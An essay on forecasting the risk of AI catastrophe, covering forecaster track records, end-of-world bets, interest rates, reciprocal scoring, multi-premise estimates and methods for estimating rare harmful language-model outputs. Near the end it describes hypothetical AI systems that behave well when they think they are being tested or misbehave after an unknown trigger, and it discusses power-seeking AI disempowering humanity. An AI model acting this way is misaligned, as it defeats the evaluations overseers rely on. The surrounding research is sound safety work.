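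Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes had been independent, together they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to be wrong on all four, so the outcomes are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and the real factor is much smaller.

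The experts' forecasts on climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast had been $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts on each subject seem to have expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

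The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and the gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

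Individual participants did not beat two very simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed current trends would continue. Even the median forecast did not beat the trend algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or improbable events that didn't happen. Assuming no change is hard to beat on such questions. The same assumption would also give the best score on AI catastrophe every year until one happened.

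The participants' short-range accuracy barely correlated with their estimates of long-range risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The Institute concludes that short-range accuracy has so far provided little evidence about whose long-range estimates to trust.

### Were the sceptics wrong about risk too?

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which suggests that their low estimates of AI risk are too low, but only to the extent that they thought the risk low because they expected slow progress. When both groups assumed, in the XPT's follow-up survey, that AI able to replace human labour would arrive, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction rose, but the AI experts' was still six times as high. Correcting the superforecasters' view of AI progress would therefore probably raise their risk estimates, but not bring them close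 to the experts'.

It also matters whether forecasters were wrong about when something would happen or about whether it would happen at all. Someone who expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035 was ten years off, and an error of that size matters much more for a forecast of catastrophe by 2030 than for one by 2100.

A stronger argument is that one assumption may have produced both the risk forecasts and the benchmark forecasts. The sceptics in the Institute's 2023 debate gave low risks partly because they thought the world usually changes slowly. If superforecasters in the XPT reasoned the same way, the benchmark results are evidence against their reasoning about risk as well as their dates. The evidence isn't strong, though, because a language model can master competition mathematics in three years while companies, armies and governments change as slowly as before.

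The near-zero correlation is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, that forecasts of AI capabilities are uninformative about risk. The participants' accuracy scores combined AI with subjects such as bioweapons and carbon capture, so the correlation doesn't show whether those who forecast AI best were more worried about it. With only 38 questions, luck also strongly affects who looks accurate, and this noise pushes any correlation towards zero.

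Forecasters think that capabilities affect the risk. The 2026 panel's median expert risks were 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. If someone accepts those figures and gives rapid progress a 20% chance, with slow progress as the only alternative, her overall forecast is 3.6%. If events persuade her that rapid progress has a 60% chance, it rises to 6.8%. A record on capabilities is therefore evidence about one part of her forecast, the chance of rapid progress, but it doesn't test the 2% and the 10%, which account for most of the dispute.

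Whether faster science is worth the added danger from engineered diseases can depend on which group's forecasts are used. Clancy (2024) examined this question with XPT forecasts in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, and calculated that the experts' figures implied an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, someone who accepts the experts' figures should not want science to speed up if they value humanity's long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figures would object only if they valued the future enormously. Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters. The results published a year later give little reason to keep or abandon that preference.

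More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One, also about capabilities, is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Why nobody collects on extinction

Prediction markets reward traders for better information without needing a record of their past forecasts, but market prices are a poor guide to the risk of extinction. A share that pays $1 if AI kills everyone by 2030 is worth nothing to its buyer, whether she thinks the risk is 0.1% or 50%, because she will be dead if it pays. The opposite share, which pays $1 if humanity survives, pays in every case in which its owner can spend the money. Traders should therefore price extinction close to zero whatever they believe. The bias is smaller for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because most traders would survive,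 although the exchange might not survive to pay them.

A bet on the end of the world can work if the optimist pays first, because the pessimist can then use the money before the world ends. The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If AI that nobody controls has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation.

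Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if there is a 50% chance that he will never have to repay. But he could have invested the $100 for thirteen years, so at a real interest rate *r* (the rate after inflation) he breaks even when the probability of doom, *p*, satisfies:

*(1 − p) × $200 = $100 × (1 + r)¹³*

| Real interest rate | Break-even probability of doom by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
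| 1% | 43% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

At a real interest rate of 2%, Yudkowsky's side of the bet is a good deal for anyone who puts the risk above 35%, and Caplan's side for anyone who puts it lower. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million and someone who puts it at 30% should therefore both take Caplan's side, so the bet can't distinguish between them. Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could have doubled his money without the bet.

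The bet doesn't even show that Yudkowsky's probability was above 35%. He explained in the comments that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he had jokingly looked for a way to use Caplan's luck to save the world. He said the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". The economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since a mortgage wouldn't be repaid after the world ended either. Other commenters pointed out that Yudkowsky might fail to pay for ordinary reasons. If Caplan thought there was a 20% chance of that, his break-even probability at a real rate of 2% would fall from 35% to 19%.

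The bet's terms also exclude some catastrophes. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, so he could collect even after a permanent loss of human control. He also wins if a person deliberately uses an obedient AI to end the world.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet with the same deadline, paying Greg Colbourn $250 against an inflation-adjusted $500. This bet has less than four years to run, so interest matters less than in the first, and the break-even probability at a real rate of 2% is about 46%. Caplan added that he had never met anyone worried about AI who was borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, as he thinks they would if they took their own view seriously.

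Whether people who expect an AI catastrophe should borrow heavily, as Caplan argues, depends on how likely they think it is. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% a year, which makes a loan at 8% interest equivalent to one at about 7%. Few people would borrow massively for that reduction. Caplan's argument has more force against someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within four years, or about 16% a year. But by her own estimate she still has a 50% chance of having to repay the loan, and she may prefer to spend what she can borrow on preventing the disaster.

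### What interest rates can reveal

Caplan's remark about borrowing can be turned into a forecast. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, for better or worse, long-term real interest rates would already be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. With less saving, borrowers have to pay more. In the simplest version of their model:

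*r = ρ + g/σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how strongly people prefer the present to the future, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. Extinction risk acts like an increase in *ρ*, because people give less weight to a future that may not arrive.

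They also checked whether rates respond to expected growth. Using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, they found that higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia tended to precede faster growth over the following decade or more. They prefer interest rates to share prices because growth might raise share prices while extinction risk would lower them.

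*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used the same reasoning to argue against early AGI, noting that the thirty-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% in May 2023. By the end of March 2026 it was 2.75%, according to the Mercatus Center's interview with one of the economists, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Halperin said this was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms, and far below what investors would demand if they shared Silicon Valley's expectations. He attributed the rise in rates since the pandemic mostly to central banks fighting inflation, and thought borrowing to build data centres had probably added to it.

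The method can detect an extinction risk only if it is large and near. In the model, an annual risk of 1% adds about one percentage point to the real rate. The worried group's 20% by 2100 is about 0.3% a year if spread evenly, so it would add 0.3 points, roughly a quarter of the rise between May 2023 and March 2026. The sceptics' 0.12% would add less than 0.002 points. No bond trader could distinguish a rate with either addition from a normal one. A 70% chance of extinction within three years would push the three-year rate to around 50%, far above its actual level, so investors clearly don't believe that.

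A jump in interest rates to 10% would also be ambiguous, because expectations of rapid growth and of extinction both raise rates. Some economists doubt that growth would raise them. Decker (2025) argues in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* that AI might bring better goods as well as more of them. If a dollar will buy something wonderful in 2040, people have reason to save it, and rates could fall. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and rates, as could people caring only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', but reply that extinction risk would still raise rates in both cases. They also acknowledge that greater uncertainty about growth can lower rates, because people save more as a precaution.

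Halperin said in the interview that the argument about death applies to people who don't care about leaving money to others. This qualification matters less for extinction than for an individual's death, because extinction would kill the heirs too.

The remaining doubt is whether investors can profit from forecasting a catastrophe correctly. In their original post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that low interest rates mean either that transformative AI is probably decades away or that markets are badly wrong about it. An investor who thinks markets are wrong can sell long-term bonds, but she profits only if other investors agree with her while there is still time to spend the money. If they realise the danger only at the end, as London's investors nearly did in 1914, her better forecast earns her nothing and barely affects bond prices.

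### Scoring forecasters on one another's answers

Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its long-range questions, lets organisers score forecasts without waiting for the event. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which organisers divide skilled forecasters into independent groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median answer. If everyone expects the others to work hard and answer accurately, each forecaster's best strategy is to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

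Forecasters can also win by agreeing on a less careful answer, which is a weakness of this method. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could agree on zero without thinking, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious work. Once they agree, none of them gains by changing their answer alone. Having one forecaster whom the others know to be conscientious, such as Anna, solves this, provided that everyone who does the work expects to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by working out what Anna will find.

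Forecasters can still shade their answers towards a bias they expect in the other group, or coordinate their answers with a friend in that group. They may also leave out evidence that they think nobody else has seen. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of fifty people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it.

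A June 2021 experiment tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes. Another, the reciprocal group, competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the first two groups were almost equally accurate (p = 0.40 for the difference), and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes (p = 0.03). Seventeen superforecasters beat all three groups on the main measure.

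This shows that the method can motivate people to forecast well when the panel they are trying to match is accurate. Superforecasters are usually accurate on questions that resolve within four weeks, so matching them is nearly the same task as predicting the outcome. But people disagree about whether superforecasters are accurate about 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, and argue that it would be worthwhile even if it improved only forecasts for one to five years ahead.

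The theory behind the method also assumes that each forecaster's evidence is unbiased, so that errors cancel out when many people answer. Errors from a shared mistake don't cancel. Suppose a whole panel puts a risk at 1% because of such a mistake, and one member discovers an argument that convinces her it is 10%. If she expects the others to miss the argument, she wins by predicting 1%. In the 2021 model, where forecasters care about both the truth and the prize, she would report something in between. If she gave the prize nine times as much weight as the truth, she would report 1.9%.

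XPT participants gave their own probabilities separately from their predictions of others' answers, so they had less reason to distort their own. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who predicted others best gave lower estimates of risk. This may be partly because people tend to assume that others think as they do. The superforecasters' answers were low, so participants who shared their views had an advantage in predicting them.

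The participants who were most accurate on the resolved XPT questions did not tend to give lower risks, although 38 questions are too few to rule out a modest connection. Those who best predicted their colleagues' forecasts did tend to give lower risks, so this is rough evidence that they were not also the best at forecasting events.

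## What can justify a very low probability for something that has never happened?

Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million gives a figure ten thousand times lower than someone who says 1%. Her forecasting record can't justify so low a figure, because nobody's record is long enough to test probabilities that low. She might instead point to similar cases that ended well, the number of things that would all have to go wrong, a calculation, tests that AI systems have passed, or humanity's survival so far.

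### Similar cases

Astronomers can justify a very low probability for a catastrophe nobody has witnessed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, cite an expert estimate of about one in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become rarer as their energy rises. They can therefore estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any on record, and they can also estimate how large an impact must be to cause a global catastrophe.

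The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use asteroids as a contrast in their essay for AI as Normal Technology, which they first published in 2024 and reissued in October 2026. They place forecasts on a spectrum. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% with the choice of reference class, which is accurate enough for insurance. Geopolitical events are harder to forecast. In 2015, a Greek exit from the eurozone could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion, and each class has its own base rate.

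Narayanan and Kapoor put extinction by AI far beyond that. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which they see as the main uncertainties.

Another candidate is what happens when a more intelligent species meets a less intelligent one. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers the argument that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans because humans are more intelligent. He finds it suggestive but far from airtight, since chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will have considerable control over how they build AI.

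The lack of a good reference class is as much a problem for very low estimates as for high ones. Suppose a forecaster counts 100 major technologies, none of which killed a tenth of humanity. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, adds one imaginary catastrophe and one imaginary safe case to the count, which gives the next technology a risk of 1/102, or about 1%. To get one in a million this way, the forecaster would need about a million harmless technologies, all comparable to AI.

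### Can we do without a number?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities, though they don't object to academics producing such forecasts or companies using them. Their concern is legitimacy. A government that restricts the release of open AI models, for example, owes an explanation to the people who would have benefited from them. A forecaster's feeling that the risk is 10% does little to justify the restriction if other forecasters, with the same evidence, feel that it is 0.01%.

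Carlsmith sympathises with scepticism about forecasts made decades ahead, but points out that we often bet on the future through our actions, even if we never state a forecast. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and cut the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. In terms of expected damage, the rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the rule because nobody knows the risk is acting as if it were below 0.1%.

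This reply shows that the government can't avoid a rough judgement about which side of 0.1% the risk is on, not that it should trust anybody's 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements themselves. They remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, which is reasonable only if an invasion is very unlikely. They also argue that estimates of AI risk are probably inflated, which requires some idea of what a less inflated estimate would be.

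Some of their reasons for suspecting inflation concern who makes the forecasts. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and they then work among others who believe it too. The forecasting community overlaps with the effective altruism movement, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) can signal commitment. Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, adds in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* that the arguments go through a similar filter. One of his colleagues observed that someone who hears the case for AI risk and thinks the risk can't be above one in a million will probably go and do something else rather than spend years refining the case against it, so the strongest version of that case may never be written.

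These are good reasons to discount the number of worried experts and the polish of their arguments. But a forecaster who ignores the experts and their arguments entirely just returns to the probability she held before she heard them, and she still needs a reason for that probability to be one in a million. Sempere gives doom a probability of about 10%, even after setting out his doubts.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record can't rule out inflated estimates of rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always states the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to answer about a hundred million questions before there was a 95% chance that F had the better logarithmic score,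 or about a trillion with the Brier score.

Those totals are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, and luck then outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule, including about 1,000 with true probabilities below 1%. That is still far more than any person will answer.

### Multiplying premises

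A forecaster with no similar cases to draw on can break the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each one. The best-known example for AI is Carlsmith's set of six premises, which all concern the period up to 2070. The probability he gives each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% |
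| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
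| All six | 5.1% |

The product is sensitive to its inputs. When Carlsmith entered his lowest and highest plausible figures for each premise, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. (He later more than doubled the 5%.)

Small changes in the probability of each step matter this much because they compound. Six steps at 60% each give a combined probability of 4.7%, six at 80% give 26%, and six at 90% give 53%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that anyone can make a conclusion look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, because people hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%.

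People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, each of six premises has a 90% probability, and if it isn't, each has 30%. Considered alone, each premise has a 60% probability, and a forecaster who multiplies those figures without adjusting for the earlier premises gets 4.7%. The correct answer is 27%, almost six times as high. If the first premise turns out to be true, AI is more likely to be hard to control, so the second premise should get 75%, the third 84%, and the later ones nearly 90%.

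A catastrophe can also happen by a route the premises leave out. For instance, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two.

He answers the charge of fallacy by arguing that forecasts with fewer steps have their own problems. Someone who directly estimates "AI will disempower humanity" may overlook how many things have to happen first, and some events really do require many steps. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He acknowledges that this check is weak because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. Sempere thinks a low product may mean that the method is biased or that the catastrophe really requires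 many things to go wrong, and that forecasters should give some weight to both explanations. He complains that people around him accepted the first and ignored the second.

Carlsmith's six-premise argument doesn't easily give a very low probability. To get one in five million, the sceptical figure that David Thorstad once gave, each premise would need a probability of about 8%. If a sceptic accepts Carlsmith's figures for the first and last premises, the other four must average about 2.4%. The sceptic would have to be almost sure, for example, that people won't have strong incentives to build capable AI systems that can plan, even once such systems are affordable. That would be hard to defend, because companies already compete to build AI agents.

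From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* defends very low figures more generally, against the intuition that any imaginable disaster deserves a probability of at least 1%. The argument is that probabilities in large systems often move towards 0 or 1. The chance that 20 coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. The paper also cites, as a historical parallel, earlier scientific and industrial revolutions that began with rapid progress and then ran into diminishing returns.

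The coin example is correct only if the coins are fair and independent. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone has supplied forty two-headed coins. The chance of forty heads is then about one in a thousand, a billion times higher than it would be with fair coins. Probabilities in large systems often approach 0 or 1, but we have to understand the system to know which, and how closely. A forecaster who is unsure which of two models is right should average their probabilities, and the average can be moderate even if one model gives a probability near 0 and the other gives one near 1.

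### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turn this point into a formula. When a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

*P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)*

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the total probability. The case where the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

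Scientific arguments may fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even in hospitals, where a mistake can kill, 1–2% of drug administrations involve the wrong dose. In a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

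An argument can fail in its background theory, its model of the particular case, or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 were experts who understood the physics and knew that a mistake could be deadly, but their model left out the contribution of one isotope, lithium-7. They expected an explosion of 4–8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

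Allowing for error in an argument can raise or lower its estimate of risk. If a report gives a catastrophe a 10% chance, a flaw in its argument could mean that the true figure is higher or lower. But if the report gives a chance of one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher, so allowing for error raises the estimate. For the same reason, allowing for error lowers an estimate of 99.9%. If the argument for that figure has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be 5%, the overall risk is about 81%.

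Ord and colleagues accept that their paper may be wrong too. But even if there is a 90% chance that we should take reports' figures at face value and only a 10% chance that the paper's correction is right, the report's estimate of one in a billion rises to about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure.

### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to fears about particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people worried that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more strange matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, many more energetic, and that the Moon and stars have survived. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year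 of operation.

That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. The argument did have a flaw, which nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years.

The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider was stronger because it combined three arguments about black holes. The first was that any black hole the collider made would evaporate at once. The second was that a black hole that didn't evaporate would probably keep its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous black holes like it. The third was that if stable, neutral black holes could swallow the Earth quickly, they would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail.

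Even so, Ord and colleagues thought the safety report should not settle the question. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from running the collider. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the risk of destroying it would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for being confident that the risk was that low without a further argument.

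Still, physicists might reasonably have been that confident, because a flawed argument for safety can have a true conclusion. When two researchers repaired the flaw in the Brookhaven analysis, the estimated risk fell to less than one in a trillion a year. The risk if the argument fails is the hardest quantity in the formula to estimate, and it determines most of the answer.

For AI, that quantity is unlikely to be tiny. Suppose a forecaster has an argument that the probability of AI catastrophe this century is one in a million, and she thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed. Without the argument, she would estimate 2%, close to the superforecasters' median. Her overall forecast should then be about 0.1%, a thousand times the figure in her argument. For her forecast to stay below two in a million, she would have to believe that the chance of a flaw was less than 1 in 20,000.

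A second argument, independent of the first and equally reliable, would reduce her forecast to about 0.005%. Independence is hard to achieve, however. Many arguments for low AI risk assume that the technology will advance slowly enough for people to notice problems and correct them. If that assumption is wrong, all of those arguments fail.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that these inputs are guesses, since a model can't be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong. That is true, and it makes a very low total harder to defend. Even with crude guesses, we can see how improbable an error must be before anyone can claim a probability of one in a million.

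### Tests without a failure

Engineers can sometimes use tests instead of arguments to justify a low probability of failure. In 1993, the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined whether testing could show that the software in critical aircraft systems fails less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Engineers would need about 340,000 years of operation without a failure to be 95% confident of this, by the same arithmetic that requires 300 events to test a 1% forecast.

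Shorter tests support much less than people tend to assume. Suppose engineers know nothing about a system's failure rate except that it has run for *t* hours without failing. If they treat all rates as equally likely beforehand, then:

*chance of no failure in the next s hours = t ÷ (t + s)*

If the system runs for 10,000 hours (a little over a year) without a failure, it has an even chance of surviving another 10,000 hours and only a 1% chance of surviving another million. A claim of one failure in a billion hours must therefore be justified mostly by something other than the test, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof. Modern AI systems don't have simple designs or proofs that they will behave safely.

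Unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers can run thousands of copies of a system at once, but few safety tests use this to repeat the same request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small language models that had been trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When sampled 10,000 times per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

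A model with no observed failures may therefore still have a small probability of failure, which matters when people use the model on a large scale. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, a service that handles a million queries a day will produce one harmful answer a day on average.

### Estimating failures nobody has seen

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate such probabilities without taking 10,000 samples per request. They adjusted a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version of it, sampled answers from that version, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the unsafe version answers a request harmfully half the time, and the original is on average 1/5,000 as likely to give those harmful answers. Then 500 samples will include about 250 harmful answers with an average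 weight of 1/5,000, and the estimate is 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 500, or one in ten thousand. Ordinary sampling would probably have found no harmful answers in 500 attempts.

The estimates mostly agreed with those from brute-force sampling, but each applied only to one exact wording. The researchers had another AI model write 25 harmless paraphrases of each request. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully five times in a trillion. For one paraphrase, the estimate was 0.15%, about 300 million times higher. For a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate rose from zero to 14% on a different paraphrase of the same request. A developer who had tested only the original wording could have correctly reported an extremely low probability while learning almost nothing about the responses users would see.

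In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the worst response among far more queries than they test. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful response, then look at the ten most dangerous queries. On a suitable scale, the highest probabilities rise in roughly a straight line with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the researchers extend the line. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemicals and biological substances were correct to within a factor of ten. Across a wider range of test sizes, the method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

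These results are useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model. But Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations only up to a factor of a thousand, and going from a thousand test queries to a billion would require a factor of a million. They also assumed that queries after release would come from the same distribution as the test queries. In practice, people who want harmful answers change their methods when the first ones fail, and users find new purposes for a more capable model.

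Some researchers hope to estimate the probability of a failure without producing an example of it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a model that acts catastrophically only if 20 internal features are all strongly active. If each is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability is 1 in 10⁴⁰, which is too low to measure by sampling. But if one hidden cause activates all 20 together, the probability is 1%. The Center acknowledges that its methods can miss such correlations, and said when it published the proposal that they had not yet outperformed methods based on importance sampling.

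Researchers have tested these ideas in small models, where they can check the answer. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) found that importance sampling did better than extrapolating from a model's internal activity, and that both did better than ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The methods that searched for an input to trigger the rare output often found none, so they gave an estimate of zero for an output known to be possible.

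Parulekar and Liu's method divides the rare event into a series of more common ones. Nine steps that each happen one time in ten make a one-in-a-billion event, and each step is common enough to measure. Carlsmith also multiplies the probabilities of his premises, but his probabilities are judgements, while Parulekar and Liu's come from repeated sampling. Their method usually did better than its strongest rival when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the rival could do better because it tended to overestimate, which may suit someone checking for catastrophic failures.

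All these methods need a way to recognise harmful outputs, usually another AI model as a judge. Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable system might cause harm that the judge fails to detect. The Alignment Research Center considers a system that behaves well whenever it classifies its situation as a test. Such a system should occasionally confuse tests with real situations, so a good enough estimate of its rare failures might still expose it. But if it misbehaves only after one particular event that the testers don't know about and can't imitate, their estimates will not reflect the danger at all.

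The tests also measure the probability of an output, which is only one step towards a catastrophe. An extremely low probability of dangerous instructions would help to justify a low estimate of the risk from that source. It would be little help in estimating what people or other AI systems might do with outputs that the judge rated harmless.

### Survival so far

The last ground for a very low probability is that humanity has survived for a long time, but if it had died out, nobody would be left to observe that. In 2010, the astronomer Milan Ćirković, with Sandberg and Bostrom, called the resulting gap in the record the anthropic shadow.

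Suppose a certain kind of disaster strikes in 10% of centuries and kills everyone nine times out of ten. Each century then has a 9% chance of extinction, a 1% chance of a disaster that people survive, and a 90% chance of no disaster. Survivors who look back see only the last two outcomes, so on average they find one disaster in 91 centuries and estimate the rate at 1.1% per century, although it is really 10%. The deadlier the disaster, the fewer past examples survivors will find.

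Should survivors correct for this? In a mild world, the disaster might strike in 1.1% of centuries and never kill everyone. After 100 centuries, survivors there would find about as many past disasters as survivors in the dangerous world. But the mild world was certain to have survivors, while the dangerous one had only about a 1 in 12,500 chance of having any.

If survivors may treat their survival as evidence, that evidence favours the mild world by a factor of 12,500. Someone who started at even odds should then put the risk of extinction in the next century at about 0.0007%. If survival doesn't count as evidence, because extinction would have left no one to observe it, the odds stay even and the risk is 4.5%. The second forecast is more than 6,000 times the first, although both are based on the same history.

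In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the historical record is not biased in the way the anthropic shadow implies. A well-known example from the philosopher John Leslie helps show why survival might count as evidence. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner, and he finds himself alive. He couldn't have observed his own death, but he should still conclude that they probably meant to miss. In the same way, survivors of 100 centuries can infer that their world probably wasn't very dangerous. In a dangerous world, survivors' low count of past disasters would understate the risk, but their survival is strong evidence that they don't live in such a world.

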